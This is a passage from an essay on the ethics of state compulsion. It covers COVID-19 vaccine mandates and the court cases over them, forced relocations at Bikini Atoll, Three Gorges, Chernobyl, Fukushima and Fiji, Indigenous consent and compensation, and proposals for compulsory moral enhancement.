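Italy and Greece limited their general mandates by age, and Savulescu cites both as examples of a selective policy. Italy required everyone aged 50 or over to get vaccinated from 8 January 2022, with a single €100 fine for refusing. From mid-February it also barred unvaccinated people of that age from their workplaces. The requirement ended in June, and the government cancelled unpaid fines in December 2024. Greece's mandate applied from age 60. From mid-January 2022 it fined people who refused €50 for the first month and €100 for each month after that, and it stopped the fines in April.

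Both countries set a lower age than Savulescu's threshold of about 65, which makes their mandates harder to defend under his test. Their penalties also affected people unequally. A fine of €100 a month is minor for a wealthy retiree but takes a large part of a small pension. Italy's single fine was mild, but people still in work faced a much heavier penalty, the loss of their wages.

The US government tried to get adults vaccinated through their employers. In November 2021 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued a rule for companies with at least 100 employees. The rule required their workers to get vaccinated or else wear masks and take a weekly test. It covered about 84 million workers, and companies could be fined nearly $14,000 per violation.

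In *National Federation of Independent Business v. OSHA*, the Supreme Court blocked OSHA's rule on 13 January 2022 by six votes to three. The majority held that Congress had given OSHA power over workplace dangers, but not over a risk that people also face at home, in schools and at sports events. OSHA withdrew the rule within two weeks. The dispute was about which public body could impose such a measure, and the Court did not rule against mandates in general. Also on 13 January, it allowed a federal vaccine mandate for health workers by five votes to four.

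New York had its own mandate for health workers from August 2021. It had a medical exemption but no similar religious one, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Rural Health's *SCOTUS Won't Hear Challenge to Health Worker Vaccine Mandate*. When the Supreme Court refused to block the rule that December, Justice Neil Gorsuch accused his colleagues of failing to protect "the unpopular and unorthodox", Howe (2021) reported in *Court rejects religious challenge to New York's vaccine mandate*.

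The state repealed the rule in October 2023, but health workers who had lost their jobs continued to sue. They argued that the rule violated the Constitution and Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which requires employers to accommodate religious practice unless this would cause undue hardship. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case (CBS News, *Supreme Court rejects legal battle over New York's COVID-19 vaccine mandate*). Gorsuch dissented again and wrote that the case would have been "well worth" the Court's time (Mealey's, *Divided Supreme Court Denies Fired Workers' Challenge To Repealed N.Y. COVID Rule*, 2026). The Court had also declined two Air Force cases in February (Kime, *Supreme Court declines COVID vaccine mandate cases*, 2026). Declining a case leaves the lower court's decision in place without endorsing it, so the justices have still not settled when such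 a mandate must accommodate religious objectors.

### Effects on uptake and trust

Many governments pressured adults to get vaccinated by requiring certificates to enter restaurants, events or workplaces. In *The effect of mandatory COVID-19 certificates on vaccine uptake*, Mills and Rüttenauer (2022) compared six countries that introduced certificates with synthetic controls, each a weighted mix of countries without certificates whose earlier vaccination figures were similar. Vaccinations rose from about 20 days before the rules began, as people anticipated them, until about 40 days afterwards. The effect was larger in countries where uptake had been below average, such as France. Mills and Rüttenauer found no effect in Germany, where uptake had been about average.

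Karaivanov, Kim, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 vaccination mandates and vaccine uptake*, used the different dates on which Canadian provinces announced certificates to estimate their effect. Weekly first doses increased by more than 60 per cent after an announcement. By the end of October 2021, they estimate, certificates had raised the share of people aged 12 and over with a first dose by up to 5 percentage points in the Canadian provinces, 8 in France and 12 in Italy. The estimate for Italy is very uncertain, ranging from 5 to 15 points. They also estimate a gain of nearly 5 points in Germany, where Mills and Rüttenauer had found none. Certificates fairly clearly brought vaccinations forward, but some of the people vaccinated might have come a few months later anyway.

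A mandate could also raise uptake of one vaccine but make people less willing to take the next. *Detrimental effects of introducing partial compulsory vaccination* (Betsch and Böhm, 2016) reports an online experiment in which participants decided whether to take two imaginary vaccines. When the first was compulsory, people who already disliked vaccination became angrier, and their uptake of the second, voluntary vaccine was 39 per cent lower. Rains and Richards (2024) found a similar pattern in the United States, where states with COVID-19 vaccine mandates had lower uptake of boosters and flu vaccines than states that had banned mandates. They found no evidence that the mandates had increased COVID-19 vaccination. The experiment isolates the effect of compulsion, but only on hypothetical choices. The state comparison uses real decisions, though the states also differed in politics and in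 how hard the pandemic had hit them.

Denmark's health authority strongly recommended vaccination and required negative tests at public events, but it left people free to refuse the vaccine because it expected a mandate to polarise the public and erode trust, Sørensen and colleagues report. Danish vaccination rates stayed high throughout 2021 without a mandate. However, Danes trust their public institutions more than most Europeans do, and a recommendation may achieve much less where people distrust the government.

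A review by the Austrian Academy of Sciences named loss of trust as a central problem of the pandemic (*OeAW coronavirus study reveals lessons for future crises*, 2023). Some interviewees quoted in APA Science's *Fazit aus der Pandemie* would have supported a mandate but worried more about deepening the divisions in society. Others, who had doubts about the first vaccines, felt excluded. Interviews like these cannot separate the effect of the mandate from that of the lockdowns, which for a time applied only to the unvaccinated.

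### Bodily integrity, changing evidence and testing

Some critics reject coercive vaccination in principle. Michael Kowalik, whom Sørensen and colleagues discuss, argues that it conflicts with physical integrity and human agency, and that people have no moral obligation to get vaccinated even when the public benefit is great and the risk to them small. A common reply is that a fine leaves the decision with the individual. But when Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (2022) considered a requirement that health and care staff show proof of vaccination, it treated the requirement as equivalent to direct interference with the body, because legislators had attached disadvantages to refusal in order to change people's decisions. The court still upheld the requirement, according to its press release *Unsuccessful constitutional complaint* (2022).

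Savulescu replies that states have conscripted soldiers in grave emergencies, often at a high risk of death or permanent injury. The comparison shows that most societies have not treated bodily integrity as absolute, though it will not persuade people who also think conscription is wrong. The Austrian court took a middle position, allowing interference with the body only when it is strictly necessary. This seems reasonable for a vaccine whose risks are small and fairly well understood. A government would find it much harder to show that an intervention was strictly necessary if nobody had yet studied its long-term effects.

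The evidence about COVID-19 changed quickly, and the effects of both vaccinating people and leaving them unvaccinated were uncertain. Doctors discovered some rare side effects only after vaccination programmes had begun. In 2022 the Austrian government's experts thought that the virus might come to cause a simple cold, or might mutate into something at least as dangerous as influenza. This uncertainty supports beginning with payment or a narrow mandate and being ready to change course, but it does not show that a voluntary policy is safer.

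The man who challenged the Austrian law argued that tests and masks were less intrusive than vaccination and better at preventing infection. The government replied that people can become infectious while a negative test is still valid, and that testing does not give immunity.

Whether a negative test should be accepted in place of vaccination depends on the aim of the mandate. If the aim is to stop infections in a restaurant, a test that morning may well be better than a vaccination six months earlier, especially if the vaccine does little to prevent transmission. It is then hard to justify admitting vaccinated people without a test while turning away unvaccinated people who have just tested negative. But if the aim is to keep people out of intensive care, a test is a poor substitute because it does not make the infection milder. A government that moves from the first aim to the second should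 also change its rules, since a person's age then matters far more than which buildings they enter.

### Review and end dates

The case for Austria's mandate was much stronger in November 2021 than in March 2022. In November, hospitals risked running out of capacity, and vaccination could relieve the pressure. By March, severe illness was less common, so the mandate would have prevented less harm, but the threatened fine and the interference with people's bodies were the same. A government that applied the four-factor test only once, when it drafted the law, would have missed the change.

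Regular reviews and end dates are both meant to keep a mandate from outlasting its justification. A mandate under review continues until someone, possibly the minister who introduced it, decides to stop it, whereas one with an end date lapses unless its supporters win another vote. Austria's law had both, along with a commission that published its assessments. Germany's requirement for health and care staff expired at the end of 2022. New York kept its rule until October 2023, almost two years after Omicron arrived and weakened the argument that vaccinated staff would not infect their patients.

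A review is more useful if the law states in advance what would end the mandate, much as Pierik and Verweij want a fixed vaccination rate to trigger a mandate. For COVID-19, the criteria could have included the share of intensive-care beds in use and the vaccine's measured effect on transmission. A mandate can also end too early. In 2022 the Austrian government's experts expected another large wave in the autumn, and a suspended mandate would have been quicker to revive than a repealed one. But suspending it would have left unvaccinated people under the continuing threat of its return.

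Ending a mandate does not reverse its effects. An Austrian who got vaccinated on 10 March 2022 only to avoid a fine could not undo the injection when the minister suspended the law two days later. In New York, the repeal did not automatically give the dismissed health workers their jobs back.

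## Compulsory relocation for weapons tests, dams and disasters

Compulsory relocation takes far more from people than compulsory vaccination does, because they lose their homes, usually their work and often the neighbours they relied on.

Governments relocate people for dams and weapons tests mainly to benefit people elsewhere, but they order evacuations to benefit the people who move. To compel an evacuation, a government therefore has to justify protecting competent adults against their wishes.

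### How the US Navy asked for Bikini

In 1946, Bikini Atoll in the northern Marshall Islands had 167 inhabitants. American forces had captured the islands from Japan two years earlier, and a military governor ran them. The US military wanted to test atomic bombs on warships and needed a sheltered lagoon under American control with few people nearby. According to the UN human rights office (OHCHR) report *Addressing the challenges and barriers to the full realization and enjoyment* (2024), the government declared Bikini its "final choice" on 24 January.

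The governor, Commodore Ben Wyatt, put the matter to the islanders on 10 February, more than two weeks later. Kiste reports in *The Bikinians*, an anthropologist's study of the community, that Wyatt had already obtained the agreement of the islanders' paramount chief, who flew in with him.

Wyatt spoke at the end of the Sunday church service. According to Weisgall (1980), the islanders' lawyer, Wyatt compared them to the Children of Israel, described the power of the bomb, and told them scientists wanted to learn how to use it for the good of mankind. He then asked whether they would sacrifice their island for the welfare of all. The islanders discussed it, and their local chief, Juda, answered that if the result would be "kindness and benefit to all mankind, my people will be pleased to go elsewhere".

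Before leaving on 7 March, the islanders repeated parts of their farewell for the cameras and acted out the negotiation with Wyatt again. A military official quoted in *Time* magazine called the removal "one hell of a good sales job".

### Why the islanders' agreement was not valid consent

According to the Navy, a community heard a request, deliberated and said yes. This apparent collective consent met none of the conditions needed to make it valid.

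The islanders were not free to refuse, as Gaviria Betancur (2025) concludes in *Visit to the Marshall Islands*, a report to the UN Human Rights Council on displaced people. Kiste doubts that they believed they had any alternative, because they were used to taking orders from their paramount chief and from colonial governments, and the Americans had just defeated Japan. Now both the chief and the governor were asking them to go. Wyatt did not threaten anyone, but he hardly needed to, because he was a military governor and had described a bomb that destroyed cities before he asked.

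The Bikini islanders also did not know what they were agreeing to. The Nuclear Claims Tribunal's 2001 *Memorandum of Decision and Order* records as undisputed that American officials told them they could return after the first tests, due to end in early 1947. Weisgall found no such date in the Navy's records, only a promise to return the atoll when the military no longer needed it. Either way, the islanders thought the move was temporary. The United States exploded 23 bombs at Bikini over the next twelve years. Nobody fully understood radioactive contamination in 1946, so even an honest official could not have explained the main risk.

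Finally, the islanders could not change their minds. The Navy had moved them to Rongerik, an uninhabited atoll with many poisonous fish and about a quarter of Bikini's land. Within two months they asked to go home, and the Navy refused. In early 1948 a doctor found them starving. The Navy took them to a camp on Kwajalein Atoll and then, in November, to Kili, a single island with no lagoon. They were a fishing people, but they could seldom fish there. They had voted for Kili, but Gaviria Betancur doubts that this choice was free either, because the authorities would not let them stay on Kwajalein.

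An invalid agreement does not by itself make the removal wrong, since a government may sometimes move people who refuse. But the usual grounds for overriding refusal do not apply here. The islanders endangered nobody, so the harm principle does not justify moving them, and giving up a homeland is too great a sacrifice to count as an easy rescue. Nor was it a fair contribution to a common defence, because the islanders had no say in it. They also bore a risk that American voters were spared. According to Weisgall, the US Atomic Energy Commission told Congress in 1953 that tests should take place overseas until it was clear that explosions at home would not endanger the public.

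The need for the tests was also in dispute. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that built the bomb, wrote to President Truman in May 1946 that laboratory methods could provide more useful information. If he was right, the removal would fail Savulescu's four-factor test even without counting the harm to the islanders.

### The failed return

In 1967 an expert committee appointed by the Atomic Energy Commission declared Bikini safe to live on. President Johnson ordered its resettlement the next year, and some families began moving back in the early 1970s, but most of the community stayed away.

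The committee had made a serious mistake in estimating how much radiation the returning islanders would receive. Only 10 to 15 per cent would come from the ground, and the rest would come from food and water. To estimate that larger share, the commission assumed that each person consumed nine grams of coconut a day, when the true figure was 600 to 700 grams. It had relied on a report whose author later suggested that the nine might have been a typing error.

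In 1975 the islanders sued to stop the resettlement until the government had surveyed the atoll properly. They said they could not make "an intelligent decision" without knowing the risks, which is almost exactly what doctors mean by informed consent. The government agreed to a survey, but its departments argued for three years about who would pay. Meanwhile, the level of radioactive caesium in the residents' bodies rose by 75 per cent in a single year. In August 1978, American ships took 139 people off Bikini in the atoll's second evacuation.

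These families had gone back willingly, unlike those who left in 1946, but they based their decision on false information. Weisgall blames most of this on negligence and indifference. Many islanders suspected instead that scientists had wanted to study them. The Department of Energy denied this, though the only way to measure the radiation people would absorb from food on Bikini was to let them live there.

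### Numbers and outcomes at the Three Gorges Dam

China's legislature approved the Three Gorges Dam in 1992, though about a third of the delegates voted against it, abstained or did not vote. The dam produces electricity and reduces flooding downstream on the Yangtze. The delegates could agree to it on behalf of the country, but the people whose towns and farms the reservoir would flood had no separate vote.

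The number of people displaced is uncertain. Wilmsen (2016), in *After the Deluge*, gives 1.13 million. Zhang (2018), in *Within but Without*, used census records and satellite images of the rising water to estimate that it had displaced 1.5 to 1.9 million. Some people whose homes stayed dry may have left because the flooding had ruined the local economy, which could explain the gap. If so, the dam harmed them, but they were not counted among the resettlers.

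Studies of how the resettlers fared have found mixed results. In the short term, migrants had better housing than before, but in most other respects they fell behind people who had not moved. In *Is Land-based Resettlement Still Appropriate for Rural People in China?*, Wilmsen (2018) followed two groups of rural households from 2003, just after the flooding, to 2011. Their incomes and social well-being improved remarkably, and their food supply became somewhat more secure. They had combined plots of land and specialised in certain crops. People who moved from the countryside into towns had lower incomes and less secure access to food than those who stayed in farming.

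Those gains are real but do not show that relocation made people better off. A survey started just after a flood begins at a low point, and the Chinese economy grew by about 10 per cent a year between 2003 and 2011, so many of these families would have become richer in their old villages too. Zhang's study is better suited to this question because it isolated the dam's effect by comparing areas that the water affected more and less badly. It found large and lasting costs to the local economy. Both findings could be true, since a family can recover while its region falls behind.

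Compensation in Chinese dam projects was often insufficient. IDMC (2017), a case study of one project by a centre that monitors internal displacement, found that families had not received enough to build adequate houses. Landslides then displaced some of them again, because their poorly built homes stood on unsuitable ground. Some farmers had less land than before and could no longer grow enough food for their families. Outcomes varied between sites, and people who moved further from the dam tended to do better.

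### How displacement makes people poor

The sociologist Michael Cernea, who worked on resettlement at the World Bank, noticed that displaced people tend to become poor in the same ways in very different countries. His model, set out in *Eight Main Risks* (1996), lists the losses that planners should expect:

| Risk | How it typically arises |
|---|---|
| Landlessness | The project takes farmland and the replacement is smaller, worse or missing |
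| Joblessness | Workers lose their employers, and small traders their customers |
| Homelessness | The payment for an old house does not cover the price of a new one |
| Marginalisation | Families fall in status, and skills that earned a living become useless |
| Food insecurity | People who grew or caught their food now have to buy it |
| Illness and death | Stress, poor water and crowding make people sick |
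| Loss of common property | Nobody replaces the forest, pasture or fishing ground that everyone used |
| Community disarticulation | Neighbours who helped one another no longer live side by side |

The risks make one another worse. A family that loses half its land grows less food and has to buy more. If it has also lost the woodland where it collected fuel, it has to buy fuel too. In the old village it might have borrowed from a cousin or exchanged a day's work with a neighbour, but they now live in another district, so the family goes into debt.

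The Bikini islanders experienced nearly all of these processes. On Kili their skill with canoes was useless, they repeatedly ran short of food, and they came to depend on American supplies after having supported themselves.

Cernea treats the eight losses as risks that a government can prevent. In *IRR*, he presents the model as a tool for finding these risks while a project is still being planned. Each risk has a counterpart that planners can aim for, such as land for people who lose land and work for people who lose jobs. Planning for these counterparts is much more useful than paying a single sum of money, because cash usually goes to the owners of houses and fields, and the last two losses in the table have no individual owner.

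The loss of trusted neighbours is the hardest to reverse. Planners can give each household a field as large as its old one, but people take years to find new neighbours they trust. Tilt and Gerkey (2016) studied farming households near four large dams on the upper Mekong in China and found that resettled households exchanged much less farm labour with their neighbours than other households did. In a poor area, a family may depend on that help to bring in a harvest.

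The model has a limit as a guide to consent. A government that prevented all eight losses would leave nobody poorer and so answer the strongest practical objection to displacement, but it would still have moved people who wanted to stay.

### Leaving people in danger, and moving them out of it

In the Marshall Islands, officials also moved some people too late. On 1 March 1954, fallout from Castle Bravo, the largest American hydrogen bomb test, fell on several inhabited atolls. Nobody had warned the 82 people from Rongelap. They had radiation sickness within a day, but the United States waited more than 48 hours to evacuate them. It never evacuated Ailuk Atoll, where officials judged the effort too great relative to the health risk.

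The people of Rongelap returned in 1957 after officials assured them that the atoll was safe. Over the next three decades they had more miscarriages, stillbirths and thyroid disease, and they repeatedly asked the government to move them. Greenpeace eventually moved them in 1985. Governments can therefore wrong people by refusing to help them leave, as well as by moving them without their consent.

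In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. According to a researcher's article on the University of Bristol's PolicyBristol blog, the authorities moved more than 110,000 people, another 50,000 left by choice, and 85,000 had still not returned after four and a half years. From 22 April 2011, anyone who entered the area within 20 kilometres of the plant could be fined.

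The evacuation itself killed people. Generation Atomic's *For The First Time, World Learns Truth About Risk Of Nuclear* (2020) reports that 1,121 evacuees died of physical and mental exhaustion in the first three years. Generation Atomic, which campaigns for nuclear power, also says that evacuees lost more life expectancy on average by leaving than they would have by staying.

That comparison is uncertain because the Bristol researchers calculated only that the evacuation extended average life expectancy by less than three months. If each of the 1,121 people who died lost ten years of life, the average loss across the 110,000 evacuees was about five weeks. To cancel a gain of a full three months, each person who died would have had to lose about 25 years, which is unlikely because most were elderly. So the evacuation may have done more harm than good if the gain was only a few weeks, but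 not if it was close to three months.

Averages also hide who gains and who loses when a single evacuation order covers everyone within a fixed distance. Evacuation protects children most, because cancers caused by radiation usually take years or decades to develop. A frail 85-year-old in a nursing home has little to gain from it but is the most likely to die after a hurried move.

### How much relocation was justified?

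Waddington, Thomas and colleagues, in *J-value assessment of relocation measures following the nuclear power plant accidents* (2017), tried to work out how many people the authorities should have moved after Chernobyl and Fukushima. Their J-value, short for judgement value, is a ratio:

J = the actual cost of a measure ÷ the most it would be reasonable to spend on it.

J is the cost of a safety measure divided by the maximum worth spending on it. That maximum depends on how much the measure extends life expectancy and how much income people would give up to live that much longer. A measure is worth its cost only if J is 1 or less. Suppose that moving a family adds two months to each person's life, and that this is worth at most $20,000 per person. If the move costs $60,000 per person, J is 3, and the money is better spent on something else.

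After the Chernobyl accident of 1986, the Soviet authorities relocated 116,000 people within months. University of Bristol researchers used the J-value to calculate that 31,000 needed to move, or 72,000 if whole communities left whenever 5 per cent of their residents stood to lose nine months of life or more. A second relocation began in 1990 and covered 220,000 people. The 900 most exposed would have lost about three months of life by staying, and the researchers concluded that none of the 220,000 should have had to go. They also considered the mass evacuation at Fukushima unnecessary.

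Toshihiro Oka reached a similar result for Fukushima by a different method, dividing each policy's cost by the years of life it saved. Most policies cost more than 100 million yen per year of life saved, roughly a million dollars at the time, and some cost close to a billion yen. His study covered food limits and decontamination as well as evacuation, so it casts some doubt on Generation Atomic's claim that clean-up and food bans are good value.

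These calculations include only money and years of life. They leave out the distress of living on contaminated land, which would strengthen the case for moving, and the loss of a home and community, which would weaken it. They also use measurements that nobody had at the start. In the first days at Fukushima, officials did not know how much radiation would escape, and an order to leave can be reasonable even if it later proves unnecessary.

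That excuse no longer holds once measurements are available. Keeping people out of their homes for years is a separate decision from the emergency order and needs its own justification. An adult who returns to a mildly contaminated town mainly risks her own health, so the harm principle gives little support for stopping her, though parents would also be deciding for their children. A less restrictive policy would publish the expected dose in each district and pay for people either to return or to settle elsewhere. This would work only if the figures were reliable, unlike the survey that families trusted at Bikini.

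### Planned relocation in Fiji

Rising seas, stronger cyclones and salt in the soil are already forcing villages in Fiji to move, but the government has had time to ask them first. Its guidelines allow planned relocation only when the community itself has sought to move and every other way of adapting would fail or cost too much.

The early relocations took place without such rules. The village of Vunidogoloa began its relocation in 2012 after seven years of negotiation, FBC News reported. In April 2023 Fiji's government launched a standard operating procedure for officials to follow (Kamikamica (2023), in *DPM Manoa Kamikamica's Speech at the Launch of Fiji's Standard Operating Procedure*). The first village to use it is Nabavatu, which Cyclone Yasa damaged in December 2020. Officials say they relocate a community only with its consent. AP-PLAT's *Climate-Related Relocation Policy for Coastal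 Communities in Fiji* (2026) likewise describes rules on community consent as central to the framework.

Relocating a Fijian village requires agreement from both the village and the community that gives it land, so a vote by the village alone is not enough. Indigenous Fijian communities own more than 80 per cent of the country's land, and in many places they regard the land and its people as parts of one whole. Global Protection Cluster (2022) points out that a move has deep cultural and spiritual consequences for both communities. Seven years of negotiation is slow compared with Wyatt's removal of the Bikini islanders in less than a month, but the Toda Peace Institute warns that conflict is likely if outside agencies impose their own timetables and do not take ties to the land seriously.

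Fiji requires collective consent to relocation, meaning that the community must have asked to move. A village that prefers to stay can choose not to ask, but a family outvoted in its own village is in a weaker position. Even if nobody forces the family out, life on the old site becomes much harder if the school, church and clinic move inland. A government that took the family's refusal seriously could let it stay, tell it plainly which services will end, and keep a plot open in the new village in case it changes its mind. Forcing the family out would be easier to defend if rescuers would otherwise have to risk their lives for it in every cyclone.

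The villagers are also choosing under pressure, which does not by itself make their consent invalid. But Fiji produces a tiny share of the world's greenhouse gases, so the countries that emit most of them cannot cite the villagers' agreement as proof that nobody has wronged the villagers. Rising seas now also threaten the Bikini exiles on Kili, one of the lowest islands in the Marshalls. Gaviria Betancur reports that most Marshallese want to stay on their land despite this.

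### Free, prior and informed consent

Article 10 of the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 2007, forbids states to remove indigenous peoples from their land by force. *The Principles of Free, Prior and Informed Consent* (2016), by the law firm Torys, reprints the article's rule that "No relocation shall take place without the free, prior and informed consent" of the people concerned. The article also requires agreement on fair compensation and, where possible, the option of returning. Article 28 gives peoples a right to redress if a state has taken or damaged their land without consent, and Article 29 covers the storage of hazardous materials on their land.

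The Environmental Law Institute (2024) notes that the Declaration does not define consent. On the usual interpretation, consent is free if nobody coerces or intimidates the people concerned, prior if the state asks before it authorises the project, and informed if they know the project's full scope and likely effects. The Bikini relocation met none of these conditions, since the US government had chosen the site before Wyatt asked.

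Lawyers disagree about whether a right to withhold consent amounts to a veto. Joffe, in *"Veto" and "Consent"*, argues that the two differ significantly. A veto, as usually understood, is an absolute power to block something, while a right to withhold consent can exist in a legal system where courts also weigh the rights of others. The Coalition for the Human Rights of Indigenous Peoples discusses consent alongside this weighing of rights, and traces it through several judgments of Canada's Supreme Court. In *Haida Nation* (2004), the court held that a people whose land claim was still unproven had no veto over what happened on the land. In *Tsilhqot'in Nation* (2014), it held that once a people has proved its title, a government that lacks its consent must justify any intrusion under a strict test.

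Critics reply that a right to refuse means little if the state can override every refusal. Some want a full veto, especially over mines and dams, because otherwise consultation becomes a formality and the project goes ahead anyway. Others would require both sides to keep negotiating until they agree.

Whether Indigenous peoples can veto a project is disputed, but the question is easier to settle for relocation because the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples uses stronger language there. For projects in general, Article 32 requires states to consult in good faith "in order to obtain" consent, which makes consent an aim. Article 10 prohibits relocation without consent. This is effectively a veto, although Article 46 allows limits on the Declaration's rights where they are strictly necessary to protect other people. An imminent volcanic eruption might meet that standard, but cheaper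 electricity would not. An older treaty, the International Labour Organization's Convention 169 of 1989, offers weaker protection. It also calls for consent to relocation, but a state that cannot obtain it may proceed after following procedures such as a public inquiry. Convention 169 is binding on the countries that have ratified it, whereas the Declaration is not a treaty.

Under either text, somebody has to speak for the people, and outsiders can exploit that. The United States moved the inhabitants of Lib Island in the 1960s because they lived near the target zone for missile tests. The islanders told Gaviria Betancur that the Americans had taken some of their leaders away for closed negotiations, then sent them back to persuade everyone else. A rule of collective consent needs to specify who decides, by what majority, and how members can challenge a leader who has agreed on their behalf.

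Limiting the right to indigenous peoples is also open to question, since a farmer on the Yangtze may be just as attached to a village where his family has lived for centuries. Supporters can answer that many indigenous peoples never agreed to join the state that now governs them, so a national vote has less authority over their land. Relocation can also endanger their culture. Gaviria Betancur cites a 2025 decision in which the UN Human Rights Committee found that displacing an indigenous people in a way that makes them abandon their customs also violates the rights of their descendants. These are good reasons to give indigenous peoples a stronger right, but they do not show that other communities should have no say beyond a national election.

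### Can compensation replace consent?

Governments routinely take houses to build roads, paying the owners the market price. Most people accept this, partly because an owner can use the money to buy a similar house nearby. Compensation is complete when it leaves people no worse off by their own standards, which is harder to achieve when there is nothing similar to buy.

In 2001 the Nuclear Claims Tribunal, which the United States and the Marshall Islands set up by agreement, awarded the people of Bikini $563.3 million: $278 million for loss of the use of their land, $251.5 million to clean it up and $33.8 million for hardship. It based the first amount on the rent that the atoll could have earned, following American case law under which courts imagine "free bargaining" between the owner and a tenant. This is a form of hypothetical consent. It assumes an owner who was willing to let the land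 and able to refuse, and Bikini had no such owner when its people were relocated in 1946.

Appraisers looked at more than 500 land deals in the Marshall Islands, with rents that ranged from $39 an acre in 1946 to $4,167 in 1997. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Loss-of-Use Damages From U.S. Nuclear Testing in the Marshall Islands*, the resulting claim was significantly overstated because the method overestimated rents. The rents may have been too high, but even an accurate rent would reflect only what someone who wanted a plot would pay for it, and the islanders had lost the only place where all of them could live together as they had before. Weisgall wrote in 1980 that they could not settle anywhere else in the Marshalls without squatting on other people's land.

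The tribunal paid a fixed sum per person per year for hardship. When it used the same scheme for the people of Enewetak, another test site, it admitted that the amount was "somewhat arbitrary" and could not fully compensate them. According to Al Bawaba's *Bikini Islanders Awarded Millions for US Nuclear Test Damage* (2001), it also said that nothing could compensate the people of Bikini for what they had suffered.

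The tribunal's fund was far too small to cover the award, and it paid the islanders $2.28 million, less than half of one per cent of what they were owed. American courts dismissed their lawsuit for the rest, and the Supreme Court declined to hear it in April 2010, according to *U.S. Reparations for Damages*, a page on the islanders' website. The United States says it has provided about $850 million to affected communities across the Marshall Islands, and that the 1986 agreement settled every claim. The Marshall Islands negotiated that agreement while still under American authority, so the compensation also raises a problem of consent.

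Compensation money is also easier to lose than land. A trust fund for the Bikini islanders' resettlement held $59 million in 2017, when the US government gave their local council control of it and removed the limit on withdrawals. Civil Beat's *Nuclear Descendants In Hawaii Are Incensed By Blown Bikini Atoll Reparation Funds* (2023) reported that by 2023 about $100,000 was left and payments to families had stopped. Giving the islanders control respected their right to run their own affairs, but their children are now without the fund as well as the land.

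Deciding whom to pay is difficult when a community shares the loss. In 1965 the United States cleared 47 islands in Kwajalein Atoll for missile tests. About 194 people lived there, but more than 1,470 had traditional claims to the land. When the government extended payments to all the claimants in 1970, each person's share fell.

Compensation can still help. The Three Gorges farmers who kept farming did better than those who moved to towns, which suggests that giving people new land works better than paying them to start a different life. The constitution of the Marshall Islands similarly requires that compensation for land include roughly equivalent land rights, or the means to obtain what the land provided. People who move together also keep some of their community. A good offer made in advance can turn a forced removal into an agreed one for people who would have accepted such terms.

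Compensating people who would have refused any offer repairs part of the damage, but it does not mean they consented. A court can award damages to a patient whose surgeon operated against her will, but she still refused the operation. If compensation could replace consent, anyone rich enough could buy the right to remove anyone else. But if nobody could ever be moved without agreeing, a single owner could stop a flood defence that protects a city. This problem grows with the size of the project and also arises with solar geoengineering. It seems reasonable to let governments override an individual owner who can find a similar home nearby, but to require a people's agreement before destroying the only place where it can live as a community.

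The timing of an agreement also matters, because people can bargain by refusing to leave only before they move. Article 10 requires both consent and an agreement on compensation before anyone moves. Before Wyatt flew to Bikini, he asked the Navy what he could promise, and it told him he could offer only the chance to submit claims for damages. Eighty years later, those claims are still open. In October 2026 the UN human rights office called for reparations, the release of classified records and an acknowledgement from the UN body that had let the tests continue, according to Tamil Guardian's *Marshall Islands still waiting for justice 80 years after US nuclear tests* (2026).

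## Proposals for compulsory moral enhancement and universal surveillance

Some philosophers worry that one person with the right weapon could kill millions. One proposed answer is moral enhancement, the use of drugs, genetic changes or brain stimulation to improve people's motives. Another is to watch everyone closely enough to stop an attack before it happens. Neither could easily allow exceptions, because a single exempt person might carry out the attack. Measles vaccination, by contrast, can keep a country safe even if a few children in every hundred go unvaccinated.

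### The argument for compulsion

In 2008 the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that if anyone ever developed a safe and effective moral enhancement, it should be compulsory. Their critic Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, quotes the five claims behind this conclusion:

1. It is much easier to do great harm than to do an equal amount of good.
2. Scientific progress, which cognitive enhancement (making people cleverer) would speed up, lets ever smaller groups, and eventually single people, harm millions.
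3. In a population of billions, some people will be wicked enough to do this unless humanity is extensively morally enhanced.
4. No moral enhancement of the necessary power exists or is likely to exist soon.
5. Until one does, scientific progress is in one respect a change for the worse.

A government could accept all five premises and still only offer the treatment to people who wanted it. The case for compulsion therefore needs a further premise, which Persson and Savulescu supplied: the people who most need moral enhancement are the least likely to choose it.

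Harris disputes the first claim. Persson and Savulescu had cited the 2007 Virginia Tech shooting, in which a student killed 32 people, most of them within minutes, and said that one can almost never save that many lives so quickly. Harris replies that in 2009 a passenger overpowered a man trying to blow up an airliner carrying 290 people, and that vaccines have saved millions. His examples refute the claim as a generalisation, but the argument depends only on the weaker point that some harms are final. No number of earlier rescues would make up for an attack that ended civilisation.

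The second claim is harder to assess. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, uses the term "recipes for ruin" for cheap, simple methods by which an ordinary person could do catastrophic damage. Nobody knows of one today. Nielsen thinks people will probably discover some eventually, and sooner with superintelligence, but he does not offer a detailed argument. He suspects that physicists and chemists find the idea more plausible than economists do because their training gives them different intuitions. A government that acted on this premise would impose a definite burden to avert a danger whose probability nobody can calculate.

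### Why the last one per cent matters

Suppose that one person in ten million would destroy civilisation if they could. In a world of eight billion, that is 800 people. A voluntary programme that reaches 99 per cent of the population leaves out 80 million. If dangerous people are as likely to accept treatment as anyone else, only eight of them go untreated. But if they all refuse, the programme makes no one safer.

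Suppose also that each dangerous person who remains has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding over the next decade, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n people succeeds is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 8 per cent for eight people and more than 99.9 per cent for 800. This is why the philosopher Robert Sparrow, in *Egalitarianism and Moral Bioenhancement*, assumes that moral enhancement would have to cover the whole of society to work as its supporters intend.

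By the same calculation, the treatment would have to be very effective. If everyone took it but it worked on only 90 per cent of dangerous people, 80 of them would remain, and the chance of disaster would still be about 55 per cent. Harris also points out that Persson and Savulescu want to eliminate a risk but expect moral enhancement only to reduce malevolence. He cites the astronomer Martin Rees's warning that someone merely incompetent could also cause a catastrophe, a risk that better motives would do little to reduce.

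Almost all of the burden would fall on harmless people, because the programme would treat about ten million of them for every dangerous person. A treatment that seriously injured one person in a million would injure 8,000 people, ten for each person it was meant to stop. That could still be proportionate if the danger was great enough, but the harmless people would not get the direct protection that a vaccine gives to most of those who take it.

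### Relative and absolute limits on the cost to one person

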